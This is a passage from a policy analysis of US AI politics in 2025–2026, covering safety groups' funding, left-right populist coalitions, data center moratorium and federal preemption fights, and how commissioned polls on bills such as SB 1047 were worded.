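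The complaint is partly about money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to super PACs that support pro-regulation candidates in both parties. Public First Action's leader, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The complaint is also about aims. Most safety groups ask companies to test and report while they continue to build AI. To people who want development to stop, this looks like accommodating the industry.

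AI companies' political spending has already made them enemies. A commenter on Transformer's article, who wants safety advocates and left-wing populists to work together, wrote that informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" after it helped to defeat Nida Allam in a North Carolina primary. In New York, rival AI interests spent $27 million on a House primary won by Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed with big money. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher told the companies, including the one that favored regulation, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

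Hauser (2026) writes from the anti-monopoly left and works with the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* argues that advocates who really believed in catastrophe would give up some of their preferred policies to prevent it, and would back measures against the industry that they might otherwise dislike.

One reply from defenders of the safety groups is that Anthropic is far from their only source of money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the company had given nothing since its first $20 million. That makes its share about a quarter of the group's total, which is still a lot for one company with an interest in the outcome.

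Another reply is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The socialist writer Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), tells the left not to dismiss the danger as an exaggeration that benefits the industry.

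These are good answers to the claim that companies invented the danger, but Shakir didn't make that claim. He works for a senator who thinks AI could end humanity. Shakir complains that safety groups ask for too little, and a survey of researchers can't show whether a group that takes company money has softened its demands.

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, people on social media accused those who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, either for left-wing causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) finds that industry insiders and political groups helped spread this story for their own reasons. But Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

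A legislator can learn more from what a group asks for than from either side's account of its motives. For example, the reviews that Carson proposed to Trump in May 2026 would cover Anthropic. This counts in Carson's favor, though not decisively, since Anthropic already supports some regulation. A group would be more convincing if it publicly opposed its donor on something the donor badly wanted. Groups should also disclose company money before anyone asks, or they may lose allies, as OpenAI's parents' coalition did.

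### Does it win over voters?

Vorland claims more broadly that attacking technology companies loses elections. In his report *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, he argues that the Biden administration's hostility to the industry drove both technology donors and working-class voters away from Democrats. He wrote it for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Apple, Google and other large technology companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025), the group hired Vorland to lead an effort to repair relations between Democrats and Silicon Valley.

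In November 2025, Democratic pollster David Shor found that the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2. Net favorability is the share of people with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one. The exact size of the gap is hard to assess because Saunders, who relays the figures in an account of Vorland's report, doesn't give the question wording or sample size, and Vorland's own essay for CalMatters omits the figures.

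Other evidence points in the same direction. Singh reports that most respondents to a national survey in May and June 2026 had a favorable view of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. Amazon was the most popular institution in the survey, just ahead of the military. Most Americans also use these companies' products regularly. In an April 2025 survey for the industry group TechNet (2025), 92 percent of voters said they used Google at least once a week.

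People are much harsher about the executives. In a poll that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) released in June 2025, Apple's Tim Cook had a net favorability of −14, Google's Sundar Pichai −38, Amazon's Jeff Bezos −45 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg −59. Customers can like Amazon's next-day delivery and still not want Bezos to influence the law. In another of the group's polls, 66 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats in Michigan said that Big Tech executives had too much influence over government policy. Tech Oversight Project (2025) also found that 66 percent of Republicans in Minnesota agreed.

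The sponsors of these polls want voters to be angry at Big Tech, just as Vorland's employer wants them not to be. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten agreed with that statement in a survey for an association of smaller technology companies that compete with the giants. In a poll by Navigator Research, 65 percent of voters in battleground areas accepted a description of AI executives as members of a "corrupt elite" that makes its money from addictive and harmful products. The question also included the accusation that they manipulate politics, so it's unclear which part voters agreed with. The Fox News poll is more useful because voters had to choose between two threats and a Democratic and a Republican firm ran it together.

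None of these polls tests whether the argument changes minds. Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, came closer, and its results favor the populists. It combined experiments on more than a thousand political videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In the firm's sample script, the narrator attacks corporations and their political allies with the line "They work for the bots. We work for you."

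The same script also promises a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, so the promises may have had more effect than the attack. In the firm's test of messages for governors, an attack on Trump and his billionaire donors did poorly. Still, Shor's November figures don't show that Democrats should avoid AI populism, because they measure how people feel about companies rather than what moves support for a party, which is what the tests of the videos measure.

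Vorland's explanation of the 2024 election is weaker still. Trump won voters without college degrees by 56 percent to 42, but many things besides antitrust policy could explain this. In the trade group's own poll, *New Election Exit Polling* (Chamber of Progress, 2024), voters overwhelmingly named high prices rather than corporate power as the economy's biggest problem. If voters cared so little about corporate power, the Biden administration's attacks on it probably didn't lose Democrats many votes.

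Vorland has better evidence about which remedies people like. In August 2024, the Democratic firm Slingshot Strategies asked voters what the FTC should work on. Data security got 87 percent support and a ban on hidden fees 79 percent, while suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp got 29 percent. This is encouraging for safety advocates, because independent testing has more in common with data security than with a breakup. Advocates may do better if they appeal to distrust of the companies and then propose a specific protection, rather than promising to punish the companies.

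The firm's own strategist, Slingshot partner Alyssa Cass, doesn't share Vorland's conclusion. She was one of five Democratic pollsters and strategists who told Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, that the party should fight the industry harder. She isn't neutral, because she had advised Alex Bores, the candidate Anthropic's allies supported in New York. But by the summer of 2026, candidates of both parties seemed to agree with her. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, found no techno-optimism in any of the campaigns and noted that even the cryptocurrency industry's ads didn't promote cryptocurrency.

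In the Navigator poll, 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. Several of the strategists expect AI to dominate the 2028 election and worry that Hawley or another populist Republican will claim the issue first.

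## Joining progressives and the populist right

Populists on the left and right both want AI companies restrained, but they distrust each other and answer to different voters. Safety advocates have tried to work with both by setting up separate groups for each side and writing statements general enough for everyone to sign. These methods have worked well for stopping bills but have not yet produced a law on frontier AI.

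### Humans First splits in two

In 2025, Joe Allen, who worked on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, began talking with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety about a popular movement on AI. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in January 2026 the Center's managing director and a colleague incorporated the group that became Humans First, and that the Center gave it a loan to get started.

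Humans First began as one organization with two coalitions. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led the left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer led the right-wing one after Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended her. In March, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall, where Allen represented the MAGA side and one organizer came from the Sunrise Movement, a group known for opposing Trump. A month later, according to the Washington Examiner, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer.

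"In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer told the Examiner, but she said the left and right used different words and worked in different ways. She also told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters and the left's would never agree about Trump. Pressure from the right probably contributed to the split. Opponents of AI regulation who had influence with Trump, such as Marc Andreessen, had been attacking the group, and Trump tends to distrust organizations that are friendly with Democrats. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left over the split, and McCoy also left. By the summer, the left coalition was still becoming a separate organization.

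Kremer is a messenger for the cause whom Republicans can't easily call disloyal. She has organized for Trump since his first campaign and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6 riot. That record also repels many progressives. Before a July protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some wrote to a local organizer, Renee Spaziani, that they were worried about marching with Humans First. Spaziani learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist on the day of the protest. More than 30 people came anyway, including Democrats, Republicans and critics of both parties. They all wanted to stop the data center and didn't need to agree about who was leading them, and few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name.

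The relaunch did not satisfy conservative critics. One researcher pointed out that Humans First raised money through a progressive platform, and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, accused it of posing as conservative while using a "leftist network" to set up protests. The critics object mainly to the group's funding. By early 2024, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million. The foundation, which is also the main funder of Transformer, is backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has invested in Anthropic. Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that she had not heard of effective altruism until recently. But the group has not repaid its loan from the Center, and she won't say how large the loan is, so a Republican aide has only her word that the group is independent.

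Some organizers still prefer a single group. *Announcing Humans in Control* describes volunteers who question candidates of every party and talk about jobs, data centers and child safety alongside loss of control. They are mostly still recruiting and expect to do more with candidates in the 2028 campaign.

### Families and faith

The Alliance for a Better Future had conservative origins. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn traces it to a group chat on the messaging app Signal. The chat's members wanted conservatives to keep passing state laws, such as age limits on AI companions, until Congress passed strong protections of its own. They then worked with Tim Estes, the child-safety entrepreneur, to design a larger organization.

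*New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that the Alliance launched in March 2026 and expected to spend at least $10 million that year. Its policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said it was possible to make "great AI with American values, not just Silicon Valley values". This helps explain why some observers call the Alliance pro-AI and others list it among the industry's critics. A Republican can support its proposals without opposing the technology. But at the launch Kelly spoke about children, workers and creators, so a legislator's office that hears only from the Alliance may never hear about the risk of losing control of AI.

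The Institute for Family Studies is closer to the safety groups. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology program, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". *Transhumanism* is the belief that technology can and should take people beyond their natural limits. Several of Toscano's allies object to it on religious grounds. Steinhauser told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing should supersede them. Allen called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

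This argument doesn't depend on a forecast that AI will destroy humanity. Allen has never believed it will, and thinks the people who warn of it exaggerate. If researchers learn how to control superintelligence, people who fear it because nobody can control it should drop their objection, while people who consider it blasphemous would still object. Both groups can support the same ban today, but they might disagree about when to lift it.

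Many religious leaders have more ordinary worries. Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors, tells them to let AI outline a sermon but never write the full text. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin, became concerned after hearing that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. Mickle reports that Grayston then hosted a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI's advocacy arm, spoke at other churches and helped write educational materials for faith leaders. A concern about chatbots and marriage therefore helped a safety group reach several congregations. We don't know whether such work changes legislators' votes, and Seismic's message test didn't include a religious theme, so it can't show how many voters one would move.

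### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives and veterans of Bernie Sanders's campaigns.

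The outcome was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on March 4. The published text has 33 principles under five themes, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. Early supporters included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The organizations included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration's website now lists 908 people and 313 organizations.

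Some of the principles are quite specific, but they say little about how to carry them out.

| Theme | One specific demand | A question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Who decides when both conditions are met, and what other countries must do |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No bailouts for AI companies | Whether to tax the companies, break them up or put them under public ownership |
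| Protecting the human experience | Tests of chatbots before release for harms such as suicidal thoughts | Whether to ban AI companions for children or make them safer |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI | How to regulate what chatbots say without limiting free speech |
| Responsibility and accountability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm | Which body writes the safety standards and enforces them |

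The drafters also left preemption, data centers, chip exports to China, copyright and racial discrimination out of the principles. The signatories, or the legislators they hope to persuade, disagree on these subjects. Disagreement over discrimination turned Colorado's insurance bill into a party-line fight, and a conservative group might not have signed a text that mentioned it.

Even so, signatories commit only to agreeing with the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO's technology institute added its own statement with eight further demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also stressed the technology's "limitations" and rejected the idea that its adoption is inevitable, a position quite different from the fear that AI will soon surpass everyone.

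Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is also a signatory. In spring 2026 he said he was focused on achieving superintelligence, according to Transformer, which quotes him defining it as whether models deliver "product value" for businesses. Under that definition, he can pursue superintelligence and still support a ban on what most other signatories mean by the word.

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. An advocate can use the list of names to show a nervous aide that people on the aide's own side are worried about AI, but it isn't evidence that those people would support a particular bill.

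### Why it is easier to block a bill than to write one

The groups that fought the 2025 moratorium each had something to lose. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child-protection law that the Texas legislature had just passed, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. Unions and musicians also had state laws to protect. Leicht writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the moratorium would have preempted "everyone's favorite idea". The groups could oppose it together without agreeing on what should replace it.

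The Senate's 60-vote rule also favors a bill's opponents. A coalition that stretches from Sanders to Bannon can win over enough senators to block a bill even if most senators in the middle ignore the coalition.

To write a law, the partners have to choose a remedy and decide who will enforce it. According to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban specific practices, such as using personal data to set each customer's price, and to abolish super PACs, while Bannon wants the president to use executive power against the technology companies. Progressives who already think Trump has too much power are unlikely to help give him control over which AI models Americans may use.

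Moderates are another obstacle, because a cautious senator may see an endorsement from both extremes as a warning. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that such alliances rarely win over 60 senators, and points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success in Congress.

The GUARD Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill show that left and right can write a bill together. The GUARD Act's sponsors agreed on one harm and one main remedy, and they included senators who aren't populists as well as those who are. So simultaneously satisfying every group that is angry about AI seems harder than getting the parties to cooperate.

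### The data center moratorium

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, tried to join progressives and the populist right. The environmental group Food & Water Watch had called for a national halt to data center construction in October 2025, when most people dismissed the idea, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sanders then took up the idea, and by February, when Denver announced a local moratorium, he could say that nobody still thought it "radical, fringe and Luddite." In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from his office, he added that the environment was not the only reason for a moratorium.

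The two sponsors announced the bill on March 25, 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also from Sanders's office, describes an immediate national halt that would last until federal safeguards ensured three things:

- AI is safe and effective, and does not threaten people's health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains.
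- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards. Without the ban, companies could build their data centers abroad instead.

Each part of the coalition could find its own concern in the bill, but the sponsors described the danger differently. Sanders said that a few billionaires were making decisions that would reshape "our economy, our democracy and the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez listed surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, then spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Shakeel Hashim observed in Transformer that she used "existential" to mean very bad, while Sanders meant that everyone might die. Sanders had given a similar warning in 1982, when, as mayor of Burlington, he wrote to President Reagan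 that nuclear weapons could "destroy all life on the planet", according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

The difference matters because Hashim expects Ocasio-Cortez to succeed Sanders as the leader of left-wing populism, and wonders whether concern about extinction will last once she does. That concern was already fading in news coverage. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) opened by saying the safeguards would protect workers, consumers and the environment.

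Hashim also criticized the bill for never defining "safe" or "effective". A future Congress could therefore lift the moratorium after passing rules on electricity prices, job losses and a weak form of safety testing. The bill would also have left existing data centers running, so companies could have kept training models in them. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, by a writer who takes Sanders's concerns seriously, argues that the moratorium probably wouldn't address them and could make things worse.

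Leicht thought that even a better bill would get worse in negotiation, because unions and environmental groups have more members and larger lobbies than safety groups. Negotiators would sacrifice the parts that only safety groups cared about, such as the export ban. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the Sanders bill did include an export ban and referred explicitly to existential risks. Safety advocates could therefore get their concerns into a first draft, but the bill never reached the serious negotiations that would have tested whether those parts survived.

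Extreme proposals sometimes help by making a milder one look reasonable, but Leicht argues that this requires moderates who want a milder version, and here they rejected the whole idea. Within hours, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania dismissed it in terms like "idiocy" and "China First". Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but Congress has not passed the bill, which Hashim had given virtually no chance.

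Local moratoriums have done much better. More than 100 communities had adopted one by the time Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. Democrats led some of these efforts and Republicans led others. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer and Trump supporter who is suing to stop a data center near his home, told Mickle that he no longer cared about anyone's party. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," he said. He and his allies only need to agree on stopping that one project.

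### Should safety advocates make a separate deal?

If larger partners will shape any bill the coalition writes, safety advocates might do better to bargain alone. In October 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed terms for such a bargain in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. His draft law would require the largest developers to publish how they test for and reduce the risks of frontier AI. Companies with widely used chatbots would have to publish how they intend their models to behave, including any changes for children.

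In return, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. General laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply. Unlike the ban, the disclosure rules would be permanent. But the safety groups' partners cared greatly about the subjects closed to the states. Parents' groups, for example, wanted laws on chatbots and mental health.

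Leicht supported a trade of this kind but thought safety advocates should hold out for more, such as light testing before release. Leicht argued that timing mattered because safety advocates and their industry opponents would both lose influence once jobs and children dominated AI politics. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, could speed this up by calling congressional offices and hinting at attack ads against anyone who worked with safety groups. Threatening an office for meeting with bereaved parents would be much riskier for the super PAC. Parents' groups and unions might then decide that safety advocates attracted trouble and stop inviting them to meetings.

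Hashim, replying in Transformer, called the deal "a terrible idea". Supporters of preemption had not found even 50 votes in the Senate, and future attempts would probably need 60. Democrats would demand more exceptions, each of which would lose Republican votes. Hashim also thought Leicht exaggerated the power of super PACs. His main objection was that a separate deal would confirm the suspicion that safety advocates were "in bed with industry", and nobody would trust them in the next fight.

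Leicht's own plan for the negotiations supports this last objection. Leicht wanted them to begin in private because a failed deal would damage safety advocates' relations with their allies. Groups that could not openly support a deal might voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they were not fighting it. A union that found out would have good reason not to work with those groups again.

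Hashim was open to a trade that would create federal rules on frontier AI and override state laws on that subject only. The partners' laws on children and workers would stay in place.

In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht added that safety advocates should be careful about whose influence they helped to weaken. Leicht argued that the technology investors around Trump at least understood AI, and that populists who understood it poorly would probably replace them if they lost influence. Leicht also thought a strong bill from a populist senator was little evidence of how populists would govern, because the senator had no chance of passing it.

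### The predictions by December 2026

Hashim was right about the votes. CNBC reports that Republicans have "tried, and failed, several times" to override state laws, and according to The Next Web (2026), the White House's offer to trade preemption for online safety rules had "yet to land" in July. Neither the Republican attempts nor the White House offer was quite the deal Leicht and Ball had in mind. The closest test of that deal was the June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which paired three years of preemption with rules for frontier developers.

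That draft lost support on both sides, much as Hashim had expected. House Democrats' AI commission rejected it, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption.

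The sponsors then moved toward Hashim's version. On July 23, they and two more members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Nat Purser, a policy director at the auditing group AVERI, had called the Sanders moratorium a "progressive policy grab bag". In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the best AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules. Hashim had predicted that a narrow deal "could actually pass", but the FRONTIER Act has not passed.

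Leicht was right that jobs and children would become the most prominent AI issues. By April 2026, Hashim had come to share some of Leicht's pessimism, citing him and describing safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. One reader replied that most populists want cheap electricity and secure jobs, which are compatible with preventing a catastrophe, so safety advocates could win their trust by supporting those demands.

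But Leicht also saw no obvious way for frontier safety itself to become a prominent issue, and that forecast has not held up. LaCasse reports that after the summer's cyber incidents, members of both parties took up proposals because they feared that developers could lose control of their models. The attention has so far produced no law, which is consistent with Leicht's claim that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice".

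The evidence on super PACs is mixed. Casar told Politico that many consultants were advising clients not to "touch the issue at all" for fear of AI money, which is the effect Leicht described. But partners did not abandon the safety groups. Consumer and family organizations signed the September letter to senators alongside them. The super PAC also made a deal harder to reach. By late 2025, Leicht complained in *The Night Before Preemption* that its campaign against Alex Bores, sponsor of a moderate safety bill in New York, had made opponents doubt that the industry would negotiate in good faith.

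The technology investors in the White House have lost influence, as Leicht thought they might. David Sacks has moved to an advisory role and Sriram Krishnan has left. Frontier policy has not obviously worsened as a result, since the administration has adopted voluntary testing and taken a more active approach to dangerous models.

Hashim's claim that a separate deal would destroy trust remains untested because safety groups never made one. Leicht's warning that the midterms would make frontier laws harder to pass is also untested until the new Congress meets in January. Some of its members have already described terms they might accept. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing", but noted that many Democrats had supported a children's bill with a federal minimum standard. Brad Carson, who has fought preemption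 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said preemption would be a "natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress first passed comprehensive federal rules.

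## Commissioned polls as a lobbying tool

In the fight over preemption, each side could show legislators a poll in which the public agreed with it. A group with a stake in a bill pays a polling firm to question voters, then sends the most useful results to reporters and legislators' offices. Safety groups, parents' organizations, technology trade associations and a chamber of commerce have all done this. The group paying for the poll chooses what to ask, what to tell voters beforehand and which numbers to put in the headline.

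The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is an advocacy group that Daniel Colson founded. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes the group as wanting to "both gauge and shape public opinion", use polling to build relationships with lawmakers, and "pressure lawmakers to take action" against catastrophic risks.

### Two polls on one bill

On July 9, 2024, AIPI asked 1,000 Californians about SB 1047, the state bill on catastrophic risk. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reported 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition. A month later, the firm Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely voters about the bill for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28 percent support and 46 percent opposition. The difference came from the questions rather than a fall in support,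 which AIPI's two August polls put at 65 and 70 percent.

| | AIPI | Bold Decision for the Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Make developers of advanced AI "conduct safety tests", and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they skipped "appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency to determine "how AI models can be developed", with fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" that ignore "state bureaucrats" |
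| Argument for it | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Argument against it | Supporters are "fear mongering"; the bill would create red tape, drive companies away and hurt small developers most | Companies could leave, taking investment and jobs with them |
| Support / oppose | 59% / 20% | 28% / 46% |
| Not sure or neutral | 22% | 26% |

The Chamber's description was loaded and partly misleading. The American Prospect pointed out that SB 1047 covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, and few people would call them small startups. The Chamber replied that its wording came directly from the bill. The poll question also gave no reason for the law. Respondents were told about jobs twice but never about danger. Just before the question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11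 million jobs.

Rosenblatt's memo then said that voters "express great concern" about what such laws would do to innovation and jobs. None of the five questions printed in the memo measured that concern, which respondents had only read about in the question wording.

AIPI's version was fairer because it gave both sides' arguments, but it wasn't neutral, since hardly anyone opposes "appropriate precautions". AIPI's July poll also shows how much support varies with which part of a bill the pollster mentions. When respondents were asked about each provision separately, 74 percent supported requiring safety measures, but only 53 percent supported a new state division to oversee companies. The Chamber's question opened with this division, the least popular provision in AIPI's poll.

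Other supporters of the bill also worded their polls carefully. The question in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) mentioned the power grid and biological weapons, and described the safeguards companies would have to add as "reasonable".

The best estimate of support for the bill probably comes from a poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, who was skeptical of regulating AI. In September 2024, they asked 1,018 likely voters a question that mentioned the new state board, lawsuits by the attorney general and the argument that the bill would concentrate power by harming open-source AI. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

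That majority was not very firm, though. When the same respondents saw lists of prominent supporters and opponents, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents. In AIPI's July poll, only 47 percent wanted their own representatives to vote for the bill, and 38 percent weren't sure. A legislator could reasonably conclude that Californians liked the idea of SB 1047 but knew little about it.

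### The pull toward agreement

On June 18, 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55 percent opposed the moratorium, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. The question gave neither side's arguments. It also didn't mention that, under the Senate's text at the time, states could keep regulating if they gave up certain federal funds.

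Three weeks earlier, Common Sense Media had released a poll of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill, close to the YouGov result. But 81 percent agreed with a longer statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

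Several things could explain the 22-point difference. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which researchers call *acquiescence*, and these respondents had no opposing statement to choose instead. The statement also made several claims at once, so someone who thought only that AI was exciting and risky might well have said yes.

Common Sense Media used the bigger number when it lobbied the Senate. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* cites the "more than 4 in 5 voters" who agreed with the statement. That figure is accurate, but the 59 percent better measures how many people opposed the moratorium.

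### Two majorities in one month

In November 2025, Republicans were considering putting preemption of state AI laws in the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that 57 percent of voters opposed adding a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", while 19 percent supported it. The trade group TechNet commissioned a rival Morning Consult survey of 1,978 registered voters. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71 percent preferred "a single national development policy" to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

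TechNet's respondents had to pick one of the two options and couldn't answer "don't know", although most of the survey's other questions allowed it and 24 percent of the voters in the YouGov poll were unsure. They then answered a dozen more questions, most of which suggested that state laws would hurt startups or help China. A single sentence gave the case for letting states lead. When Morning Consult asked the original question again, the majority had grown to 75 percent, and TechNet put that figure at the top of its findings.

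Those arguments added only four points, so most of the majority came from the choice respondents were offered, since almost anyone would find fifty separate rulebooks unappealing. TechNet also changed the meaning of another result. Respondents had agreed that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI, but TechNet's list of key findings left out the word "national," which turned a statement about defense into one about security rules in general.

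Both majorities may still be real, since someone can want one national AI law and also object to Congress blocking state laws before it has written that national law. Neither poll included a question on whether people would give up their own state's law in return for a particular federal law, which is the choice a preemption deal presents. More recently, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reported that a majority of Massachusetts voters wanted their state to lead on AI safety rather than wait for other states or Washington.

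### How a poll reaches an office

Sponsors can give a poll result to a reporter before anyone else has seen the questions. The Chamber got its SB 1047 figures into Politico's California newsletter, which people in state politics read, just before the legislature's final votes, and did not publish the full results until later that day. An aide who had read only the newsletter would have seen the numbers without the question's wording. Once the wording was out, state Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen".

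Safety advocates benefit from press exclusives too. On September 16, 2026, while senators were negotiating an AI safety bill, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) exclusively reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken that same week, 76 percent said they prioritized safety most in AI, and 12 percent said innovation. The published results don't identify who paid for the survey, and the question didn't mention any downside to choosing safety.

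A Politico poll from that week did mention a tradeoff. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. An advocate who shows a security hawk the 76 percent will probably hear about this result in reply.

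Groups also time polls to influence particular decisions. In March 2026, as a House committee took up the KIDS Act, National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) presented a survey of 1,511 parents under a headline calling the bill a "Big Tech Giveaway". In 2024, when Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported that 65 percent supported the bill as written. Legislators amended the bill anyway, meeting many of Anthropic's objections.

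Members of Congress can easily dismiss a national poll as reflecting the views of other people's voters, so some groups pay for polls in a member's own district. In May 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were about to release their draft on frontier AI and preemption, the Tech Oversight Project surveyed 866 likely voters in his California district and 637 in her Massachusetts district. The group published *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) on June 4, the day the draft made the news.

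| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose weakening state laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backs this | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backs this | 53% | 66% |

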